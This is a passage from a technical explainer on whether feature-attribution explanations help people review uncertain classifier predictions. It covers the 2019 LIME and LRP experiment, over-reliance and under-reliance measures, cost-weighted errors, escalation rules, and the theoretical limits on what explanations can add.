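| LIME | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.50 / −0.45 | 0.31 / −0.34 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 | 0.50 / −0.54 | 0.33 / −0.44 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.60 / −0.43 | 0.60 / −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 | 0.47 / −0.53 | 0.28 / −0.44 |
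| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.59 / −0.49 | 0.33 / −0.30 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.51 / −0.42 | 0.56 / −0.45 |
| Decision trees | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 | 0.60 / −0.40 | 0.29 / −0.50 |

LIME had a large lead on justification, and that lead hardly depended on whether the classifier was right. On both datasets, its evidence scored 0.64 for wrong predictions, so people who saw it usually guessed the same wrong class as the classifier. Such evidence could persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong prediction.

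In the review task, every method scored well when the classifier was right and badly when it was wrong. On the Amazon reviews, random phrases scored 0.54 and −0.55 respectively, as one would expect if people mostly ignored the phrases and accepted the prediction. If people were confident in half of their right answers and half of their wrong ones, those scores imply that they followed the classifier about 86% of the time when it was right and 87% when it was wrong. Someone who accepts every prediction with the same confidence scores exactly zero overall on this set, and most methods scored close to zero.

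LRP with phrases did best overall, with 0.08 and 0.17. The decision trees beat it on the Amazon reviews but came last on the abstracts. They often found fewer than three phrases, and these sometimes overlapped. Such phrases may have been enough to tell praise from complaint but not to separate three academic subjects.

A high justification score was a poor guide to how well a method would do on doubtful cases. Across the nine methods, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.4 for the reviews and 0.1 for the abstracts. With so few methods neither figure means much, but neither is negative, so the experiment does not prove that good justifications make for bad review.

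No method did well at revealing behaviour. For the reviews, the worse classifier had gone through the training data once instead of eight times. For the abstracts, it had learned each subject from one narrow branch, such as quantum physics for the whole of physics. The best scores for telling the classifiers apart were 0.07 and 0.12, and the Amazon participants agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance. People tended to prefer whichever classifier came with more highlighted fragments, and some marked a classifier down for fragments that ran across the end of a sentence, though neither has much to do with which classifier is better.

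### Class-discriminative methods

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute the different results to how well each method separates the classes. A method is class-discriminative if its evidence clearly points to one class and not the others. The term comes from the Grad-CAM paper, in which Selvaraju and colleagues tested this property with 43 workers. The workers saw visual explanations of photographs containing two kinds of object, and had to say which object each explanation showed. They were right 44.44% of the time with an older, sharper method alone and 61.23% of the time when it was combined with Grad-CAM, compared with 50% for guessing.

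In the 2019 experiment LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees were class-discriminative, while LRP and DeepLIFT gave acceptable evidence mainly for correct predictions. One reason may be what each method explains. With two classes, a network computes a raw score for each and turns the difference into a probability:

$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})}}$$

LRP starts from the raw score of the predicted class, $z_{\text{pos}}$, and divides it among the words. Suppose a phrase adds 0.4 to the positive score and 0.9 to the negative one. LRP lists it as evidence for "positive", although the phrase lowers the probability of "positive". LIME measures changes in the probability itself, so it would list the phrase as evidence against "positive". Something similar may have happened with "not what I wanted" in the tongs review. This can't be the full explanation,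 because Grad-CAM-Text also starts from a single raw score and did well. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) avoids the problem by attributing the difference between two classes' raw scores.

Researchers working on images had already noticed that LRP could produce similar maps for different classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) made LRP maps for a network's three most likely classes and for a random set of others. The maps were almost identical, and all of them highlighted the object in the foreground. The researchers attributed this to neurons that are inactive for an image, which receive no relevance whichever class is being explained, so the same pixels are highlighted every time. To correct for this, they made a second map for the opposite concept, such as "not a zebra", and subtracted it from the first.

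In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the fault to particular versions of LRP. One popular version passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and the product of many such matrices converges to a matrix that always produces the same pattern. The choice of class then changes only the pattern's strength. The basic version of LRP keeps the negative contributions and avoids this problem.

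Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a close variant of the basic version on networks with few layers, so the proof doesn't cover their case. DeepLIFT passed Sixt and colleagues' tests, yet it was about as weak as LRP at justifying text predictions. The evidence that LRP separates classes poorly in this experiment is therefore its justification scores, which show a weakness rather than a complete failure. LRP's phrases scored 0.44 on the abstracts, compared with 0.29 for random phrases.

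Grad-CAM does not always separate classes either. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the most highlighted 5% of pixels for a network's top two predicted classes. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. Grad-CAM passed on only one of four ImageNet networks, and failed on that one too when the researchers took the map from a different layer. Their own method, which removes features that the predicted class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with, passed on all four. A reviewer of a doubtful case needs this kind of comparison with a close runner-up, but the test used only images that the networks had classified correctly.

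### Why would a weaker method help reviewers?

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's explanation is that LRP's phrases are good evidence for the classifier's answer when it is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Unconvincing phrases make the participant look to the counter-evidence, which probably belongs to the true class. If LRP lists a phrase under the wrong heading, it does little harm, because people can recognise what the phrase suggests, as with the bandit abstract. LIME finds good fragments both for and against the classifier's answer, which leaves people undecided, and its single words give them little information.

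The first part fits the abstracts. When the classifier was right, LRP's phrases scored 0.60, about twice as much as either random baseline, while LIME scored no better than random. LIME's poor result makes sense if it was showing a real conflict. A classifier that gives an answer a probability of 55% has usually found evidence for both sides, such as "pathetic" and "thanks" in the moderation example. Accurately showing the reviewer this evidence explains why the classifier was uncertain but doesn't settle which side is right.

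The second part does not fit the results. If LRP's counter-evidence drew people towards the true class, its phrases should have beaten random ones when the classifier was wrong. On the abstracts they scored −0.26, against −0.25 for random phrases. On the Amazon reviews they scored −0.43, better than random phrases but the same as random words. The bandit abstract is one example of a caught error, but the averages show no general ability to catch errors. If the effect is real, LRP's phrases seem to have stopped people from rejecting right answers or made them surer of those answers.

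The display also mattered. LRP's word version scored −0.02 and −0.06 on review, compared with 0.08 and 0.17 for the phrase version, although both start from the same word scores. Random phrases did no better than random words, so any benefit came from combining LRP with phrases.

### Weaknesses of the design

Hiding the text is the biggest departure from ordinary review. The experiment hid it because people who can read an Amazon review will usually judge it without help, which would reveal little about the explanation. But participants then have to reconstruct a document from six fragments, so the experiment rewards fragments for conveying information that a real moderator would already have. In the clearest example, the bandit abstract, the successful explanation told the participant nothing that the first few lines of the abstract wouldn't have. Phrases also reveal up to four times as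 many words as single words do, an advantage that would mostly disappear if the text were on the screen.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) places tests of this kind in the middle of a three-level scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim. Tests at the lowest level involve no people, those at the middle level involve non-experts doing simplified tasks, and those at the highest level involve experts doing their actual jobs. The highest-level tests are often the most useful for decisions, but they are still rare for attribution methods.

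The experiment also had no group that saw only the predicted class and its probabilities. Random fragments are an imperfect substitute because they can help, as real pieces of the text, or distract. When random phrases scored 0.29 on correctly classified abstracts, people may have been rejecting right answers that they would have accepted without any fragments. LRP's 0.60 would then only match the score people would get without fragments, but the data can't show whether this is the case.

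The experiment also used an artificial mix of cases, with as many wrong predictions as right ones. That is sensible if the aim is to measure both equally well, but it means that accepting every prediction earns zero points overall. A more realistic mix would be roughly 60% right, as expected from a well-calibrated two-class classifier on predictions between 0.5 and 0.7. If the abstracts had that mix, and scores on right and wrong predictions stayed the same, participants would average 0.26 with LRP's phrases, 0.07 with random phrases and 0.05 with LIME. A participant who accepted every answer without looking, and was confident half the time, would average 0.15, which is higher than the LIME average.

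The differences between methods are small for the amount of data. On the same assumption about confidence, the gap of 0.15 between LRP's phrases and random phrases on the abstracts is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap on correct predictions alone is more than two standard errors, but with this many methods and columns, a few gaps of that size will occur by chance. On the Amazon reviews, where each score averages three people's answers, LRP's phrases scored only 0.03 higher than random words.

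A comparison with DeepLIFT gives another reason for doubt. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's appendix lists both methods' output for four texts. LRP and DeepLIFT chose the same top three phrases of evidence in all four, and the same counter-evidence in the two low-confidence cases. Yet in the review task on the abstracts, LRP's phrases scored 0.17 and DeepLIFT's scored 0.02. If the two methods agreed as often on the other texts, participants mostly saw identical explanations, and the difference in scores comes from who happened to answer which question. Each question got only one answer, so differences between participants were not averaged out.

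The networks are long out of date. They processed phrases of at most four words, using fixed word vectors, and could hardly connect "comfortably" with a "didn't" further back. Current language models make different mistakes, and attribution methods have changed too. For example, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains text classifiers built on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, by contrasting the classifier's internal activations on a text with its activations on texts from other classes. The ranking of LRP against LIME on a 2019 network is therefore weak evidence about how newer methods perform on newer models.

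The division into three purposes has lasted better than the ranking. Lertvittayakumjorn kept it as the starting point of a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, and built a separate tool for each of two needs. One lets people use explanations of a text classifier to debug it. The other explains a simpler type of classifier, whose rules are easier to inspect, and helped people carry out an unfamiliar task.

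## How to judge whether a review decision improved

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni scored every mistake alike. An organisation with a review queue has to count accepted wrong predictions and rejected right ones separately, because the two mistakes can have very different consequences.

Suppose the discussion site's reviewers handle 200 doubtful predictions, of which 120 are right and 80 are wrong. For now, they can only accept or reject each one, and rejecting it means choosing the other class. Without explanations, they accept 90 of the right predictions and reject 50 of the wrong ones, so 140 decisions (70%) are correct. With explanations, they accept 108 of the right predictions but reject only 36 of the wrong ones, so 144 decisions (72%) are correct.

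### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In the example, explanations raise over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong predictions, from 30 of 80 cases (37.5%) to 44 (55%). They reduce under-reliance, the rejection of right predictions, from 30 of 120 cases (25%) to 12 (10%). The two-point gain in accuracy does not show that reviewers accept 14 more wrong predictions and reject 18 fewer right ones.

These figures depend only on final decisions, like those in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of X-ray diagnosis. They don't show whether the model changed anyone's mind. A moderator who accepts a wrong "violation" may have been about to remove the comment anyway. To separate the two cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people for an answer before showing them the model's advice, then let them revise it. They calculated two rates from these pairs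 of answers:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{correct first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the model's advice agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the model or on herself.

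Suppose the site's reviewers also give first answers, and these are correct for 80 of the 120 right predictions and 60 of the 80 wrong ones. The reviewers then disagree with the model 100 times. The model is right in 40 of those disagreements and the reviewers are right in 60. If they never drop an answer that the model confirms, the rates are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
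| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Kept a correct first answer (RSR) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The explanations make reviewers more willing to give up their own answers, whether right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern. When explanations included examples, RAIR was higher than with feature-based explanations, and RSR was lower than with no explanation.

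Some studies define "over-reliance" more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where someone abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. By that definition, over-reliance in the example rises from 10 cases to 24. The other 20 wrong acceptances are not counted because the reviewers had made the same mistake on their own. The percentage also depends on the denominator. Over-reliance rises from 17% to 40% of the cases where a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice, but from 10% to 24% of all initial disagreements. Over-reliance rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

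Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. LIME highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that people had not simply followed the model more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. This conclusion is too strong, because their test statistics are compatible with a fall of about 10 points in RSR, as large as the rise in RAIR.

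Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. A moderator in an ordinary queue would probably see the comment and the model's answer together. The two rates help explain why decisions changed, but a test of whether review improved should follow the procedure that reviewers will use.

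### Agreement, trust and satisfaction

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Twenty had people answer before and after seeing the advice, and 20 used lay participants or crowd workers.

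Eight of the studies also reported how often people agreed with the model. In the invented example, agreement rises from 60% to 76%, which looks like a success unless someone checks which predictions the reviewers accepted. Even a measure that accounts for correctness can hide the problem if it combines the results for correct and wrong predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Only the separate results for wrong advice show that people had not become better at overriding it.

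Signal detection theory measures reviewers' ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones separately from their general willingness to accept predictions. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies it to explanations in recommender systems. Its sensitivity measure is 0.5 for someone who can't tell the difference and 1 for someone who always can. By the standard formula, the site's reviewers score 0.78 without explanations and 0.79 with them. The matching measure of bias, where −1 means accepting everything, moves from −0.29 to −0.83, so nearly all of the change is in willingness to accept.

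Trust ratings measure decision quality even less directly, because trust is an attitude. A person can distrust a model and still follow it for lack of a better option. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with more trust in the model had higher RAIR and lower RSR. A higher rating would therefore suggest that people less often reject the model's advice when it is right, but more often give up a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

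People who check a system's advice carefully may give a low rating for how much they relied on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the system also followed its advice more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. But those who used the underlying evidence reported less reliance. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

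Reviewers' satisfaction can also rise without their decisions improving. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, asked professional fraud analysts to rate their confidence and the quality of the information they had. Explanations raised both ratings but did not improve the analysts' decisions. Ratings may still predict whether people will put up with a tool.

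### What the mistakes cost

Accuracy gives the right ranking only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Suppose accepting a wrong prediction does the site 5 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1. Without explanations, the reviewers' mistakes do 30 × 5 + 30 × 1 = 180 units of harm. With explanations, they do 44 × 5 + 12 × 1 = 232 units. Accuracy is two points higher with explanations, but the total harm is 29% greater.

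The explanations prevent 18 wrong rejections but add 14 wrong acceptances, a net reduction of four errors. They still increase the total harm if a wrong acceptance is more than 18/14, or about 1.3, times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

The comparison looks worse still when it includes people working alone and two rules that need no reviewer:

| Procedure | Correct decisions | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected | Total cost |
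|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 60% | 80 | 0 | 400 |
| Reject everything | 40% | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Reviewers without the model | 70% | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| Reviewers with its predictions | 70% | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| Reviewers with predictions and explanations | 72% | 44 | 12 | 232 |

Rejecting everything has the lowest accuracy and the lowest cost. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a person with advice outperforms either the person or the model alone. Only the reviewers with explanations pass this test on accuracy, but they do worse on cost than every other procedure except accepting everything. Schemmer and colleagues allow for this difference by saying that the right standard depends on the task.

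Amarasinghe and colleagues used costs from a real business. Their analysts reviewed online purchases that a fraud model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase's value, and a blocked legitimate purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy of any group, 83.2%, but also the highest loss, 11.6% of the possible revenue. Analysts who saw the model's score without explanations had an accuracy of 82.2% and a loss of 8.9%. Ranking the groups by accuracy alone would have put the group with the highest loss first. Neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in loss was statistically significant, so the results don't prove that LIME did harm.

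About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so approving every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, more than any group of analysts lost. The analysts were therefore worth having here, even though they were less accurate than approving everything.

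### When to escalate

A real reviewer often has a third option, to escalate the case. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is wrong, $L$ the loss from any wrong decision, and $c$ the cost of escalation. With two classes, accepting has an expected loss of $pL$ and overriding has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. If escalation always leads to the right answer, the reviewer should escalate when

$$\min(p,\,1-p)\times L > c$$

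With $L = 100$ and $c = 20$, she should accept when $p$ is below 0.2, override when it is above 0.8, and escalate in between. If $c$ is above 50, she should never escalate, because even at $p = 0.5$ a guess has an expected loss of 50. With three or more classes, overriding is riskier than this rule implies, because the replacement can be wrong too.

An explanation changes the outcome only if it moves $p$ across a boundary. If a moderator starts at 0.4 and an explanation lowers her estimate to 0.25, it may be informative, but she still escalates and the loss is still 20. If it lowers her estimate to 0.1, she accepts. The expected loss then falls to 10 if the new estimate is accurate, but rises to 40, twice the loss from escalating, if the explanation was merely persuasive and the true chance of error is still 0.4. Value-of-information analysis builds on the same reasoning to calculate what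 an ideal decision-maker could gain from an extra signal.

The rule also applies when the losses are unequal. With the losses of 5 and 1 from the queue of 200, and a loss of 0.5 for each escalation, a reviewer should escalate when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. Escalating all 200 cases would give a total loss of 100, less than any procedure in the table above. A team testing explanations should include this option among its fixed rules if it has enough senior staff.

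In most experiments, participants give only a final label. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* and found that people are usually shown a prediction they can follow or ignore. Raees and Papangelis found that reliance measures still come mostly from classification tasks in which people accept or reject advice. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* predicted whether a student would graduate or drop out, and those in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) accepted or rejected a loan. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) studied second opinions from other people, which resemble escalation, except that the participant still makes the final decision.

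Requiring participants to choose a label tests a different threshold from the one at which a reviewer would escalate. If an explanation moves $p$ from 0.45 to 0.55, a participant who must choose will change her answer, but a reviewer with the costs above would escalate in both cases. If it moves $p$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the participant's label stays the same, but the reviewer no longer needs to escalate. An experiment without an option to escalate can therefore report a change that wouldn't affect the reviewer's decision and miss one that would.

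In the fraud study *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts could only accept or decline a purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with an option to escalate to a senior analyst, which in practice often means contacting the customer. They counted each escalation as 600 seconds and assumed that the senior analyst was always right. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases when they saw only the transaction data and 2.2% when they also saw the model's score. That drop would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds by which the average decision time fell, so most of the apparent gain in speed depends on the researchers' choice of 600 seconds.

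### How good is the human review itself?

Senior reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong one time in ten, each escalation in the example with $L = 100$ carries an expected loss of 10 on top of its cost of 20. The reviewer should then escalate only when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include the success rate of human review in a formula for the reliability of a whole system:

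$$R = (1-e)\,a + e\,a_h$$

Here $e$ is the share of cases sent to people, $a$ is the accuracy of the answers accepted automatically, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. Chatrath and colleagues applied the formula to 16 AI systems that audited 750 medical cases and sent the least confident answers to review. No clinicians took part, so they assumed that people would resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly. That assumption also capped the reliability of every system at 90%.

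Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest rate of review success at which each system would still meet a reliability target of 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to review and needed reviewers to be right 67.7% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna sent 41.6% and needed 89.0%, so it would have missed the target with reviewers who were right 88% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues warn that review success may change with the threshold, because cases selected for low confidence can be harder than the rest. Reviewers' success on ordinary cases is therefore a poor estimate of their success on low-confidence ones.

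Under the formula, an explanation that raised reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 72% would add about 0.6 percentage points to the whole system's reliability at Sonnet 5's review rate. An explanation that persuaded reviewers to accept more wrong answers could reduce reliability by as much or more. Neither effect would be visible if $a_h$ were assumed rather than measured.

### What to compare explanations with

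To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it. They can use the following comparisons to answer different parts of that question.

| Compared with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who see the case alone | The combined effect of the prediction, its confidence and the explanation |
| Reviewers who see the case, the prediction and its confidence | The effect of adding the explanation |
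| Reviewers who also see random highlights | The effect of what the explanation contains, apart from its mere presence |
| A fixed rule, such as accepting or rejecting everything | Whether the review is worth its cost |

A study has a serious flaw if it leaves out a group that sees the prediction and its confidence but no explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better than without the model, but the prediction alone might have helped just as much. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* avoids this problem. One of its groups saw only the loan application, another also saw the prediction with its confidence and the model's accuracy, and four more saw different types of explanation as well. However, no group saw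 meaningless explanations, so a benefit could come from people slowing down whenever an explanation appears, rather than from its content.

The 2019 experiment had no group without highlights, and random highlights are an imperfect substitute for one. Amarasinghe and colleagues included both controls, plus a third in which the "explanation" listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp. But they had only three analysts, who worked through the conditions in sequence. Of the explanations, the analysts saw TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, first and the random and irrelevant ones last. They took longer with TreeSHAP than with random explanations, perhaps because they had learned to ignore explanations by the end. Randomising the order would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of each method.

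The mix of right and wrong predictions matters as much as the control groups. In the invented queue, 60% of the predictions are right, and explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 72%. If only half were right and reviewers accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates, explanations would lower accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. The earlier fraud study used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15%. Reweighting balanced results to match the real queue assumes that reviewers behave the same way in both settings, but analysts who are used to seeing little fraud may behave differently.

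## Whether an attribution tells the reviewer anything new

The case for explanation-assisted review comes down to a short argument:

1. Low confidence picks out cases where a person can add something.
2. The attribution shows the reviewer something about the case that she would otherwise miss.
3. She uses it selectively, following the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.
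4. So her decisions improve.

The second premise needs testing, even though it can seem obvious. The moderator needs to know whether the comment on her screen breaks the rules. The attribution shows her that "pathetic" adds 1.3 to the classifier's score and "thanks" takes away 0.9. She couldn't have worked out those numbers herself, but they describe how the classifier handled a comment she can already read.

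### What an ideal reviewer would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal reviewer would gain nothing from such a table. Their ideal reviewer sees the whole input and the model's prediction. She also knows how often each combination of the two goes with each true answer, and she always picks the option with the best expected result. If $R$ is her expected score, $X$ the input, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation, then

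$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

The proof relies on the fact that an attribution method computes its scores from the input and the prediction, so anyone who has both could run it herself. The same comment with the same prediction always produces the same table of scores. Suppose a moderator is reviewing a comment, and 30% of comments with exactly the same text break the rules. Seeing the table doesn't narrow down that group, so her best decision doesn't change.

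The formal version relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. A signal generated from another signal, without any further information about the truth, can't be more useful than the original for any decision. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this, because randomness unrelated to the truth adds no information.

An attribution contains information that the confidence score lacks, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would do better if she also had the tables. The proof applies here because the actual reviewer can read the comments.

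By the same reasoning, the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who already has everything the model took as input. Yet predictions do help real people, as they did in Chu and colleagues' age-guessing experiment. The theorem is therefore compatible with explanations being useful, but it implies that any benefit must come from some limit on what the reviewer notices, knows or has time to work out.

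### Which limits an attribution could make up for

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe three kinds of reviewer who fall short of the ideal. The first takes in the input imperfectly. She might skim the comment, noticing "pathetic excuse" but missing "thanks for the sources", and highlighting could draw her attention to the phrase she missed. The second takes in everything but chooses badly, perhaps because she is short of time. An attribution may help her decide quickly whether to trust the prediction if she compares the highlighted words with the ones she would have relied on. The third doesn't know how inputs relate to the truth. She gains nothing unless the explanation directly gives her something like the probability that the prediction is right.

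*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about people who know nothing about the task. Once they have seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their sense of when the model is wrong. The paper gives the example of an alien that sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but it can't tell whether the connection is a good one.

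A reviewer can judge whether the model used relevant information and whether that information pushed the prediction in a sensible direction. If a model that predicts reoffending relies on race, or treats education as a sign that someone will reoffend, she has a reason to doubt it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people agreed with the model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions, and also when the researchers had removed the cues that let people use their intuitions. Neither kind of agreement is a good sign unless the intuitions, or the model, are right.

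An attribution could help a reviewer who would recognise the decisive passage but has overlooked it. A reviewer is unlikely to overlook a passage in an 11-word comment, but much more likely to do so in a forty-page complaint. An attribution is no help to a reviewer who already knows everything about the task, and little help to one who knows nothing about it.

An experiment with written justifications, rather than attributions, suggests how much the reader's own ability matters. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model's answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the question and the answer, and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's justification. With so few students, the drop could easily be due to chance.

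The researchers gave the same task to other language models. The justifications raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when the models had to reply without reasoning first, but only from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could reason first. The justifications seem mainly to have replaced reasoning that a capable reader would do anyway.

### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities that show how much an explanation could help and how much it does:

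- The *theoretic value* is the gap between the ideal reviewer's score when she sees the input and her score when she knows only how common each answer is. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of the ideal reviewer's score that people's decisions without the explanation don't already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the change in people's actual average score when they receive the explanation.

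Suppose 55% of the comments in the site's doubtful queue break the rules, so someone who always answers "violation" is right 55% of the time. An ideal reader would be right 90% of the time. The moderators are right 75% of the time when they see only the prediction and 78% of the time when they also see an attribution.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | 90 − 55 | 35 points |
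| Human-complementary value | 90 − 75 | 15 points |
| Behavioural value | 78 − 75 | 3 points |

With the attributions, the moderators gained a fifth of the accuracy they had been missing. If they had already been right 89% of the time, no explanation could have added more than a percentage point, and the site could have found this out by running a short trial without explanations. An explanation's behavioural value can also be negative, because people often don't ignore useless explanations.

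### Two older experiments reanalysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to two experiments. The first is from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019). Participants had to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones written by paid workers. Without help they were right only 51.1% of the time, compared with 87% for a simple linear classifier. In each version of the task, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

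Participants who saw the classifier's answer were right 61.9% of the time. Those who also saw a heatmap were right 72.5% of the time. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in blue, darker for larger weights. Another group saw the answer with ten randomly chosen words shaded instead.

In the second experiment, Bansal and co-authors asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. They compared four kinds of highlighting, including two-sided and adaptive versions. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed accuracy. The baseline is the prediction alone for the hotel reviews, and the prediction with its confidence for the others.

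| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Opinions of books | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to +0.01 | All within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Opinions of beer | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 | All within −0.03 to 0.01 |

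Guo, Ustun and Hullman explain the contrast by how much useful information people's own decisions lacked. In the hotel task, decisions made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the second experiment, the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions, since most people can tell whether a review is favourable. Researchers could have predicted the poor result from a trial without explanations.

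The estimates of the theoretic and human-complementary values are rough. No two reviews are the same, so the researchers had to group similar reviews to estimate how an ideal reviewer would do. They warn that this estimate is strictly an upper limit only if participants also see the grouped versions, but the original participants read full reviews. The changes in accuracy don't depend on this grouping.

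### What the random heatmap implies

Most of the benefit didn't come from learning which words mattered. The random heatmap contained nothing about how the classifier reached its answer, yet it produced about 7 of the 10 points that the real one did. The remaining 3 points could be chance, as the two intervals overlap a good deal.

The gain in accuracy probably came from participants agreeing more often with a model that was much better than they were. If shaded words of any kind make people 10 points more likely to follow a model that is right 87% of the time, whether or not it is right in a given case, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points. The same rise in agreement would add very little accuracy on a queue of uncertain predictions.

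Lai and Tan report that people agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. They take the difference as evidence that people found useful information in the real weights, but it may also be that the words with the largest weights simply looked more convincing. The accuracy and agreement figures together imply that people with the real heatmap followed about 79% of the classifier's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. If they followed a model at the same rates on a queue where it is right 55% of the time, they would do no better than the model alone.

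The gap between right and wrong answers was statistically significant with the random heatmap but not with the real one. This doesn't support the idea that the real weights helped people catch errors, though it also doesn't prove that random shading is better for catching them. Telling people that the classifier was about 87% accurate worked at least as well as the heatmap, raising their own accuracy to 74.6%. Even falsely telling them that it was right only half the time helped.

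A few people do seem to have learned something from the weights. A separate group saw the heatmap without the classifier's answer and did slightly better than people without any help. One participant had noticed in the training examples that the reviews with the most highlighted "my" and "I" were fake, and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Most readers would miss this real clue, but it is about fake reviews in general, and Lai and Tan suspect that the improvement might have disappeared without the training examples.

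### Showing people what they tend to miss

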